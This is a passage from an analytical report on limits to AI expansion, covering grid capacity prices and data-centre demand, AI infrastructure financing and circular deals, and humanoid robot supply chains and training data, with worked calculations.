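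Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17–20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the state's utility regulator. The $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay at auction prices, since some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts.

High prices have so far attracted very few of the new power plants they are meant to encourage. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 megawatts in the latest auction, or 0.4% of the total, and PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. The auction took place about 23 months before the delivery year, whereas a new gas turbine can take five years to arrive. Lahvis and colleagues also blame permits, uncertain demand and a price guarantee that lasts only one year. Most of the extra money therefore goes to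 existing plants. It may keep some old ones open, but customers are paying scarcity prices and getting little new supply.

A price cap saved customers $9.9 billion in the auction for 2027/28, according to estimates by PJM's independent market monitor reported by Utility Dive. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment. Because turbines are so scarce, a higher price would probably have added little capacity by 2028, though it might have encouraged more plants for later years.

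### How much of the increase data centres cause

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's cost to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, to them, according to BTW. Divided among PJM's 67 million people, the $6.3 billion comes to about $94 each per year. Businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay part of that, so the effect on household bills is smaller.

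Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres for 2027/28, $6.2 billion was for ones that hadn't been built at the time of the auction. If developers cancel these projects or finish them late, other customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres, according to POWER Magazine. Duplicate and speculative projects make such forecasts unreliable. PJM has proposed excluding new large loads from its auctions from 2029/30 unless they bring their own supply, according to the American Public Power Association.

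The monitor's percentages are easy to misread as shares of the blame. They estimate how much less the auction would have cost without data centres, but a similar calculation can make slow construction of power plants look just as responsible. Suppose that 100 gigawatts of capacity is available at $100 per megawatt-day and anything beyond that costs $325. Data centres need 10 gigawatts and everyone else needs 95:

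with data centres: demand is 105 GW, so the price is $325
without data centres: demand is 95 GW, so the price is $100
with data centres and 10 GW of new cheap plants: supply is 110 GW, so the price is $100

Removing the data centres or building the plants would bring the price back down to $100, so the whole increase could be blamed on either the data centres or the lack of new plants. Lahvis and colleagues take roughly this view, calling data centres the main driver of the risk of shortages but also blaming the obstacles to new supply.

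PJM also changed its rules from 2025/26, so that year's ninefold price jump had several causes. It adopted a new method for judging how much each plant can be relied on, and it brought Dominion's area, with its many data centres, back into the auction. The monitor's estimates are still good evidence that data centres raised the cost by billions of dollars, and the latest shortfall is hard to explain without their demand.

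PJM sets its target reserve so that it should run short of power on about one day in ten years. A shortfall in the auction leaves a smaller reserve, which raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't make them certain. If demand did exceed supply on a very hot or cold day, PJM would have to order utilities to cut off some customers.

### Local opposition, permits and halted projects

The Week's *Data centers* reports that several billion-dollar data-centre projects face widespread local opposition and permitting delays. A local ban does little to stop the industry if developers can build in the next county.

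Some local governments impose a moratorium, which temporarily suspends new permits. Developers can challenge it in court, but they lose time whether they sue or wait. If towns with good grid connections refuse a project, the developer may also wait longer for power at the next site. Refusals would limit the growth of AI only if they spread to most of the places with available power, or if states or countries imposed them.

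State regulators can already stop a very large project. In New Mexico they blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Oracle's Project Jupiter. According to The Week, Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which a company uses to limit its liability when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract. Generating power on site lets a developer avoid the interconnection queue, but a pipeline to supply the fuel needs its own permits.

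Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Permitting delays have also put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt.

The economist Todd Buchholz argues that opponents of data centres are worrying about a temporary problem. He says the land and electricity needed for a given amount of AI should keep falling, just as computers that once filled a house now fit in a hand. He is probably right about each unit of computing, but data centres won't necessarily need less in total. The largest ones have kept growing even though chips have become more efficient for years. Buchholz also thinks communities should make developers pay for power, water and grid upgrades, which would deal with the effect on bills more directly.

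### How much planned capacity is late or cancelled

Goldman Sachs estimates that only about half of planned data-centre capacity may get built in the near term, The Week reports. This is close to NYU DRI's figure for American data centres planned for 2026. Neither figure, as reported, breaks down the shortfall by cause or separates late projects from cancelled ones, although a site that opens six months late is a much smaller loss than one that never opens.

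Many planned projects were never likely to succeed. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, says first-time developers are building almost half of the American data-centre pipeline. Power-plant developers drop most of the projects they put in the interconnection queue, so completing half of all planned data centres would be a fairly good result by comparison. The figures are stronger evidence that announced plans exaggerate future capacity than that construction is collapsing.

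The reported causes of delay include shortages of gas turbines and workers, weak grids, slow permits and local opposition. There is no good public estimate of how much delay the shortage of workers causes by itself. Electricians are a plausible bottleneck, since data centres, substations and power plants all need them. Higher pay can quickly attract electricians from other building sites, but training new ones takes longer, because an American apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. As with turbines, the richest developers can probably get the workers they need, while housing and smaller projects wait longer.

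If sites fall far enough behind, AI companies could end up with finished chips and nowhere to run them. Unused chips lose value as newer ones improve. At the recent rate of improvement, a new chip is about 1.6 times as fast as one that was new a year ago. In 2026 this was a risk for individual companies more than for the industry, because chips were scarce and a company without a site could probably find another company that had one. It would become a risk for the industry if chip production grew faster than the number of usable sites.

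Chipmakers might not notice the change at first. The Wall Street Journal's Asa Fitch suggests that they can't tell how much data-centre capacity is being built and how much stands idle. They record a sale when they deliver a chip, even if the customer has nowhere to plug it in.

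## Money: what happens if investment cannot keep growing

A data centre waiting for a transformer or a permit earns nothing, but its owner still has to pay interest and rent. The build-out relies on investors who provide more money each year before they know how much AI will earn. If they stopped, projects would fail even where chips and electricity were available.

### How companies pay for the build-out

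The biggest cloud companies paid for their early AI data centres mostly out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. By mid-2026 their capital spending was about to exceed the cash from their operations. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years and that about half would come from outside investors, mostly as debt.

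Much of that debt is in bonds. Hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of them in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than 40% of the almost $700 billion that the five largest planned to invest this year.

Companies also use private credit, loans from investment funds instead of banks or bond markets. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one project or one set of chips. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by the investor site Augment, which couldn't confirm that the deal had closed. In November SpaceX raised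 $32 billion to fund access to chips, also off its balance sheet, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

Much of this investment depends on long purchase commitments. An AI developer promises to pay for computing capacity for many years, and the company building the data centre borrows against that promise. Repayment of the loan then depends on the developer's future revenue.

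### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Some of the money comes from companies that expect to get it back as sales. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia, with amounts listed in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*:

Nvidia → Anthropic: up to $10 billion of investment
Microsoft → Anthropic: up to $5 billion of investment
Anthropic → Microsoft: $30 billion for cloud computing
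Microsoft → Nvidia: payment for chips to provide that computing

The two suppliers' investment could cover up to half of what Anthropic pays Microsoft. In a larger deal, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion on top of the $8 billion it had already put in, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Amazon's investment covers at most a third of that spending. Anthropic has to get the rest of the money for both deals from customers and other investors, so these sales are more than suppliers paying themselves.

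Such circular deals are risky mainly because they concentrate losses. If Anthropic's growth disappointed, Amazon would lose cloud revenue and its stake would fall in value at the same time. The supplier's investment also makes demand look somewhat stronger than it would be otherwise.

Nvidia also guarantees other companies' debts and leases. By its July quarter, it had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, plus more than $7 billion of investment in AI cloud companies, according to Michael Parekh's *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (2026). In August it announced a guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, and in return OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there (Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026)).

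Nvidia's immediate risk is smaller than the $105 billion. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) found from company filings that each of the campus's nine guarantees starts only when its building is ready, and that Nvidia doesn't expect the first to start before 2028. By mid-November Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees. But its customers already owed it $81 billion, more than its third-quarter profit of $64.9 billion.

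### Short-lived chips and long commitments

A dollar buys about 30% more AI computing each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate it buys 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 times as much after five years, so the owner of a five-year-old chip would have to rent it out for about a quarter of the original price to compete with new ones. Buildings and power contracts can last for decades, so someone has to refill the building with new chips several times. Even a lender who financed only the building depends on that later investment.

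A shortage can hide this ageing for a while. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, because demand grew faster than supply.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how far ahead a developer now has to commit. On 2 November 2026 it disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. Neither total includes another $150–175 billion of likely payments that have no fixed dollar commitment (The National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*).

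EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the broad timing. The yearly averages here are simple divisions.

| Period | Committed spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The commitments for the next twelve months slightly exceed that, even before staff pay. From late 2027 the company needs about $117 billion a year for compute alone.

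These payments would be hard to cut quickly. About 80% of the $518 billion of spending in an earlier confidential prospectus was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

But committing too little is also expensive. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When customers wanted more than it had booked, it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice and at much higher prices. This was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

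### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another.

The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion. This includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Many of these obligations pay for equipment the companies want, so the total is a poor guide to likely losses. The Bank is concerned that one company may finance a project, supply it and buy its services, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who would bear a loss.

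Losses can also spread through investors who own several kinds of asset. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported that companies on the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, and that the Bank thinks hedge funds that were cutting their borrowing made the swings larger. In a worse fall, investors might have to sell government bonds to cover losses on AI shares.

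So far the effects on other markets have been limited. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank judged British banks resilient and announced plans to lower some of their capital requirements on the same day. The Bank warned of a weakness in the financial system but didn't forecast a crash. It also thinks AI borrowing may be raising interest rates worldwide. If so, AI is crowding out other borrowers by taking up scarce capital, and households and governments already pay a little more to borrow.

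### How long two laboratories can outgrow the industry

The leading AI developers have been able to grow faster than the supply of compute because they started with a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably more than one million. Together they had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute. Smaller developers, other companies' cloud services and the systems that choose advertisements and videos used much of the rest.

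OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Suppose the two companies start with 20% and both rates continue. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ
share reaches 40%: t = ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years
share reaches 80%: t = ln 4 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 4.8 years

Counting from the end of 2025, that means mid-2028 and late 2030. Total compute would have grown about 200-fold, so other users would still have about 50 times as much as at the start.

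If the two companies started with a 15% share, they would need 5.8 years to reach 80%. The result is sensitive to the growth rates. Sales of AI chips have recently grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's installed compute slowed to that pace while the two companies kept quadrupling theirs each year, they would go from 20% to 80% in just under three years.

Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can't grow much faster than the world does. Fourfold growth would then need far more capital spending each year:

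growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar
at 30% more compute per dollar: 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1
at 60% more compute per dollar: 4 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5

The 60% figure is roughly what the 2025 data imply, when newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold and hyperscalers' capital spending grew by 70%. Either way, spending has to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.5 trillion in 2028 and about $6.3 trillion in 2029, even at the lower rate. The 2029 figure is around 5% of the $118 trillion the world economy produced in 2025. Epoch AI thinks spending this much would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

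### Larger projects take longer to prove themselves

An earlier Epoch AI article, based on figures from mid-2025, gives a different reason to expect slower growth. Each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because the laboratory has to wait for bigger things:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
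| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major fab upgrade | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Investors don't know whether AI will earn enough to repay a thousandfold expansion, so Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion first, then check the revenue before deciding whether to fund more. Bigger projects take longer to complete, so investors have to wait longer for each check. Epoch AI calculated that one laboratory would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if existing trends continued, but that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

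The delay could be smaller. Developers can start on permits before they have all the money, and xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect on lead times might be only half its estimate.

So far investors haven't waited, and companies facing longer lead times have committed money earlier instead of growing more slowly. The forecast assumed, based on OpenAI's spending, that its compute would keep growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic has signed contracts that run to 2045. Committing money earlier makes a mistaken forecast of demand more expensive.

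### What a sudden stop would look like

AI could keep improving and investment could still stop. Lenders would only have to conclude that revenue will arrive later than the payments.

Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips and have little other income, would probably fail first. They came under financial strain in the autumn of 2026. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30% in October, according to iXBT's Russian report *Nvidia может поручиться за долги строителя дата-центра Anthropic на десятки миллиардов долларов* (2026). Yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, Parekh reports, so new borrowing would have been very expensive.

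The British neocloud Nscale shows how a project can get stuck waiting for financing. It has a $45 billion contract to provide Anthropic with a 460-megawatt site in West Virginia, but it lost $1 billion on revenue of $141 million in the first half of 2026. Nscale needs the contract to attract lenders. According to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*, it hadn't yet secured the money to build or equip the first building, and Anthropic can leave if the financing isn't in place by a deadline.

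Nvidia was therefore discussing a guarantee of the construction debt. If Nscale couldn't pay, Nvidia would take over the building temporarily and help find a buyer and a new tenant. That works for one failed project, but if many failed together, Nvidia would be looking for tenants when few companies wanted more space, and its chip sales would be falling too.

Power problems can cause the same trouble. Microsoft dropped a planned Nscale site in Britain after its grid connection slipped into the 2030s, iXBT reports.

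Losses would hit the neoclouds first, then their lenders, guarantors and suppliers, including memory makers with new plants about to open. Hyperscalers would probably cut their orders but survive, since they have other profitable businesses.

Most finished data centres would keep running under new owners. Electricity is only about 11% of the yearly cost of a site like OpenAI's in Abilene, so a new owner would earn more by renting out the chips cheaply than by switching them off. Smaller companies and universities might get compute they can't afford today. Half-built sites would be worth much less, because a buyer would still have to pay to finish them.

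The world's compute would also keep growing for some time. Suppose it has just tripled to 100 units, so the last year added 67, and that a dollar buys 30% more each year:

spending stays flat: 187 after one year, 299 after two
spending halves and stays there: 143 after one year, 200 after two

Even with half the spending, compute would double in two years, compared with ninefold growth at the old pace. The calculation leaves out chips wearing out and assumes that chips are installed as soon as the money is spent. In practice, chips and buildings already on order would make the slowdown smaller in the first year.

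### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, but some executives claimed that it doubled every hundred days, and companies built networks to match. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products. When credit became scarce, Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, and equipment makers lost both the sales and many of the loans.

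Investors can lose their money on a technology that succeeds. Internet use kept growing through the crash, but not fast enough for companies to repay their debts. Lucent's loans to its customers are also a precedent for Nvidia's support for its own.

Much of the fibre laid before the crash sat unused for years but was still valuable when traffic caught up, so later buyers got a cheap network. AI chips, by contrast, would be worth little after five idle years. The lasting assets from an AI bust would be buildings, substations and grid connections.

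AI's position is also stronger in two ways. Most of the new fibre was dark, or unused, whereas AI developers in 2026 paid extra for compute because they couldn't get enough. Today's big AI companies also have positive cash flows, a difference that the Bank of England stressed in December 2025, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The cash-flow argument applies to the hyperscalers but not to neoclouds like Nscale, whose finances look more like those of the failed telecoms companies.

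### Whether revenue can grow fast enough

The best reason to doubt that investment will suddenly stop is how fast customers' spending has grown. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in all of 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about twice what its commitments require over the following year. Its November listing raised about $81 billion, part of it for existing shareholders, according to the Associated Press. Investors were therefore still willing to buy after the October falls.

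Anthropic's revenue growth can slow a lot before the company can't afford its compute commitments. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. If it rose by only 10% a quarter after that, it would reach $30 billion a quarter by early 2028. That is $120 billion a year, enough to cover the commitments, which average $117 billion a year. Anthropic would also have to pay staff and other costs, and the compute payments may not be spread evenly, but its cash could cover a shortfall for a while.

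However, quarterly growth was down from 144% in the second quarter, and Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. If competitors keep cutting prices, usage can grow quickly while revenue doesn't.

Anthropic's valuation depends on slightly faster growth than that, sustained until 2030. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) calculated that the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's funding round in May required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Reaching that from $68 billion a year takes growth of roughly 50–60% annually for four years, or 11–12% a quarter. Anthropic could miss this target and still pay its suppliers, but its shareholders would lose money and the company would find it harder to raise more.

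An industry-wide stop therefore looks unlikely while compute is short and revenue is growing this fast, though some neoclouds may well fail. A gradual slowdown is much more plausible. If revenue grew 10% a quarter, or 46% a year, and each dollar bought 30% more compute each year, revenue would pay for about 1.9 times as much compute each year as the year before. That is less than half the fourfold annual growth that OpenAI has been used to.

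## Robots: motors, magnets, gears and training data

Robots, like data centres, need chips and batteries, but most of their cost is in the parts that make them move. They also need training in physical work, and there is no store of data for that. Both problems are clearest in humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape.

### Inside a humanoid robot

Each joint in a robot has an actuator, which combines a motor, a position sensor, control electronics and a gear or screw that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. McKinsey estimates that a humanoid's parts cost $30,000 to $150,000.

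The cost shares in this table come from McKinsey. The market shares for gears and screws come from Humanoid.guide (2026), an industry information site. The share for on-board chips comes from the site's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain*.

| Part | Share of parts cost | Main makers | How fast output can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actuators | 40–60% | See the next four rows | Limited by gears, screws and magnets |
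| Motors | Part of actuators | Many makers of car and appliance motors | Quickly |
| Magnets | Part of actuators | China, about 90% of processing | Slowly outside China |
| Strain-wave gears | Part of actuators | Harmonic Drive (Japan) 50%, Chinese makers 42% | Slowly |
| Roller screws | Part of actuators | SKF (Sweden) and a few others; Western firms have 47% of precision screws | Slowly |
| Sensors | 10–20% | For force: ATI (US), OnRobot (Denmark) | Slowly for force and touch, quickly for cameras |
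| On-board computer | 10–15% | Nvidia, over 80% | As fast as chip supply allows |
| Frame | 5–10% | Many | Quickly |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL (China), LG and Samsung (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Quickly |

These estimates come from companies that sell advice and reports, but engineers' own parts lists show a similar pattern. Computers and motors account for 90% of the $6,000 parts cost of the small research humanoid described in *ToddlerBot* (2025). *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes another open-source humanoid, whose 22 actuators cost $3,512 at American prices and $2,693 at Chinese ones.

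A strain-wave gear gets a large reduction in speed from very few parts. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the teeth on the outside of the cup into a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. Suppose the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202. Each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only two teeth:

reduction = 200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100 to 1

The gear teeth have to fit almost perfectly, so a manufacturer needs special machine tools and measuring equipment to expand. Customers also test the gears for a long time before they buy. Chinese makers charge 30–70% less than their rivals and are catching up with Harmonic Drive.

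A planetary roller screw turns rotation into a strong push. Designers use it mainly in knees and ankles, where the load is heaviest, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report*. Factories made only about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids in 2025 and could have made 19,000, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*. Companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids that year, so most of those robots must have had few roller screws or none.

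Stronger robots would need many more screws. If each robot used six, the 2025 capacity would be enough for about 3,200 robots a year. A company building 1,000 robots a week would need 312,000 screws a year, 16 times that capacity. Designers can use rotary gears instead, but those handle heavy loads less well.

Motors are easier because manufacturers can adapt existing production lines. Dechang, a Chinese company that started out making vacuum-cleaner motors, now makes joint motors for robot hands, according to Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine*. Another motor maker, Leili, more than doubled its sales of robot parts in the first half of 2026, though these were still only 0.77% of its revenue. The United States has no such production lines to adapt. US factories don't wind motors for humanoids at all, according to *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues,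 2026).

### Hands

Hands are the hardest part to manufacture. One common design, which pulls the fingers with cables, needs 15 or 16 tiny motors per hand. The hand and forearm of the current Optimus contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, and workers still do much of the assembly manually because the automated equipment can't always align them, according to Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, a Romanian summary of a report by the news site The Information.

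Touch sensors also wear out. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2026 that it is hard to make sensors that last more than a few thousand uses, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. A hand that grips something every ten seconds reaches 3,000 uses in about one eight-hour shift. Tesla is developing a replaceable glove that holds the sensors, so that the whole hand won't need replacing when a sensor fails.

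### When magnets ran short

Small, strong motors need rare-earth magnets. After China began requiring export licences for some rare earths in April 2025, Tesla couldn't get enough magnets for the motors in Optimus's arms. Musk said the shortage left Tesla with robots that had no arms and set the programme back by two or three months.

Magnets explain only part of Tesla's delay. Tesla had planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025, but in June it stopped ordering key parts, reportedly because the design wasn't ready for mass production, according to the German report *Tesla-Aktie im Fokus*. Fast Company's *Elon Musk fails to deliver on his Cybercab and Optimus promises* cites supply-chain sources who said Tesla had bought parts for 1,200 robots and built close to 1,000 before it halted production. That is about 80% short of the plan, which is more than a delay of two or three months can explain.

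Musk now wants to make all the parts in the United States, which would be expensive. Morgan Stanley estimated that an earlier version of Optimus cost about $46,000 to build with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them, according to the Bulgarian report *Китай затруднява плановете на Илон Мъск за хуманоидния робот Optimus* (Dir.bg).

The United States also restricts the trade. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made humanoids and other mobile robots, citing security. American laboratories have few affordable alternatives. The Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for about $13,500, and 74% of its humanoids go to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Bethel and colleagues support the aim of the rule but argue that subsidies for final assembly won't fix the dependence, because the choke points are in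 the components.

### How many robots companies make

Global shipments of humanoid robots were about 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). They rose to more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, cited in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

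The nine-month figures in this table combine Counterpoint's third-quarter shares with its first-half figures in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). UBTECH's target comes from ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Tesla's weekly output and its goal for 2026 come from TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026). Its goal for 2027 comes from ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

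| Maker | 2025 | January–September 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 5,100 | about 14,300 | – |
| Unitree (China) | 4,200 | about 11,200 | – |
| UBTECH (China) | 1,000 | about 4,100 | 5,000 of its Walker S factory model in 2026 |
| Tesla (US) | 150–500 | several hundred a week by late summer | 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 |

Tesla isn't among Counterpoint's five largest suppliers, although several hundred robots a week would add up to thousands per quarter. It keeps most of them for testing and data collection, so they probably don't count as shipments. Among other American makers, Figure AI is aiming for 12,000 robots a year and Boston Dynamics, owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, for 30,000, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*.

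Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). That gives an HHI of at least 9,400 by country, close to gallium's, but only about 2,900 by company.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. Estimates for the first half of 2026 are 19,100, 22,000 and, for Chinese makers alone, over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The estimates differ partly over whether a robot with a humanlike torso on wheels counts as a humanoid. AgiBot sells many of these, and Unitree objects to counting them.

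Forecasts for all of 2026 range from just over 50,000 robots to the 100,000 that Chinese officials expect their country to produce, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. By Counterpoint's count, reaching 100,000 would take about 62,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, almost four times the third quarter's total. Cheap small robots might narrow the gap. PrimeBOT, whose models start at about $3,000, built its second 5,000 in two weeks.

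Tesla missed its targets, but forecasters underestimated Chinese makers. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Much of that growth is in robots that greet visitors or perform, tasks that are easier than factory work. In the first half of the year, 33.6% of humanoids went to entertainment, 27% to data collection and research, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics.

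### The missing training data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody has kept a similar record of the motor commands and forces needed to fold a shirt or plug in a cable.

Robots have much less training data than language models, as a rough comparison shows. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Tesla has trained its Optimus robot on more than 500,000 hours of data.

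time to read 11 trillion words at 15,000 an hour: about 730 million hours
730 million ÷ 500,000 ≈ 1,500

An hour of robot data holds more raw information than an hour of reading, because it includes video, so robots may not need 1,500 times as much. But much of that information is repetitive, and a robot learns little about other rooms from a thousand recordings of the same task in the same room.

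The most direct way to get data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records every movement. The equipment is cheap. *I3L* (2026) lists about $2,500 of parts for a pair of small arms that an operator moves by hand and the robot copies. The operator's time costs far more. At $30 an hour, 730 million hours would cost about $22 billion. That is only 3% of what the five largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, but the work would occupy 365,000 operators and as many robots for a year. That many robots is several times the number of humanoids built in 2026.

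Video of people working is far more plentiful than recordings from robots, and a robot can learn from it what a task looks like and the order of its steps. But video doesn't record how hard a person squeezes, and human hands move differently from robot hands, so developers usually combine the two kinds of data.

In simulation, thousands of robots can practise at once without breaking anything. This works well for walking but less well for handling soft or slippery objects, because small errors in simulated friction can make a skill fail on a real robot.

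Companies can also let robots practise on their own. Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" of 10,000 to 20,000 robots, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. If 20,000 robots practised for 16 hours a day, they would collect about 117 million hours a year, over 200 times what Tesla has now. But Tesla would need 40 weeks to build 20,000 robots at 500 a week, so a shortage of hands also slows data collection.

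### Work outside demonstrations

Figure AI's robots worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. They averaged one part every 50 seconds and about five hours of work per weekday. These totals don't show how often the robots failed. Such work requires very high reliability. At that pace, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time makes a mistake about every 83 minutes, and if each mistake stops the line, someone has to stay nearby.

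This was also a single, repetitive task. Playtech reports that Optimus can take days to learn even basic jobs and may behave unpredictably in situations it hasn't trained for. In China, Galbot's robots now work in pharmacies as part of daily operations, but most projects in factories and warehouses are still trials. Counterpoint expects faster growth there in the first half of 2027.

### Robots that build robots

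Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that these limits could eventually disappear. If AI could do all the thinking and robots all the physical work, robots could build more robots, along with the factories and mines they need. The growth rate of output would then depend on how quickly the whole system could copy itself.

Here is an example with made-up but plausible figures. Each new robot needs its share of everything that supports it:

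robot: $30,000
factory and machine tools: $150,000
mines, refineries and power plants: $70,000
full cost: $250,000

These prices include the materials in the robot and the buildings. Suppose the robot produces goods worth $150,000 a year after paying for materials, power, repairs and the replacement of worn-out equipment, and that all of this goes into expansion:

growth = 150,000 ÷ 250,000 = 60% a year
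doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.6 ≈ 1.5 years

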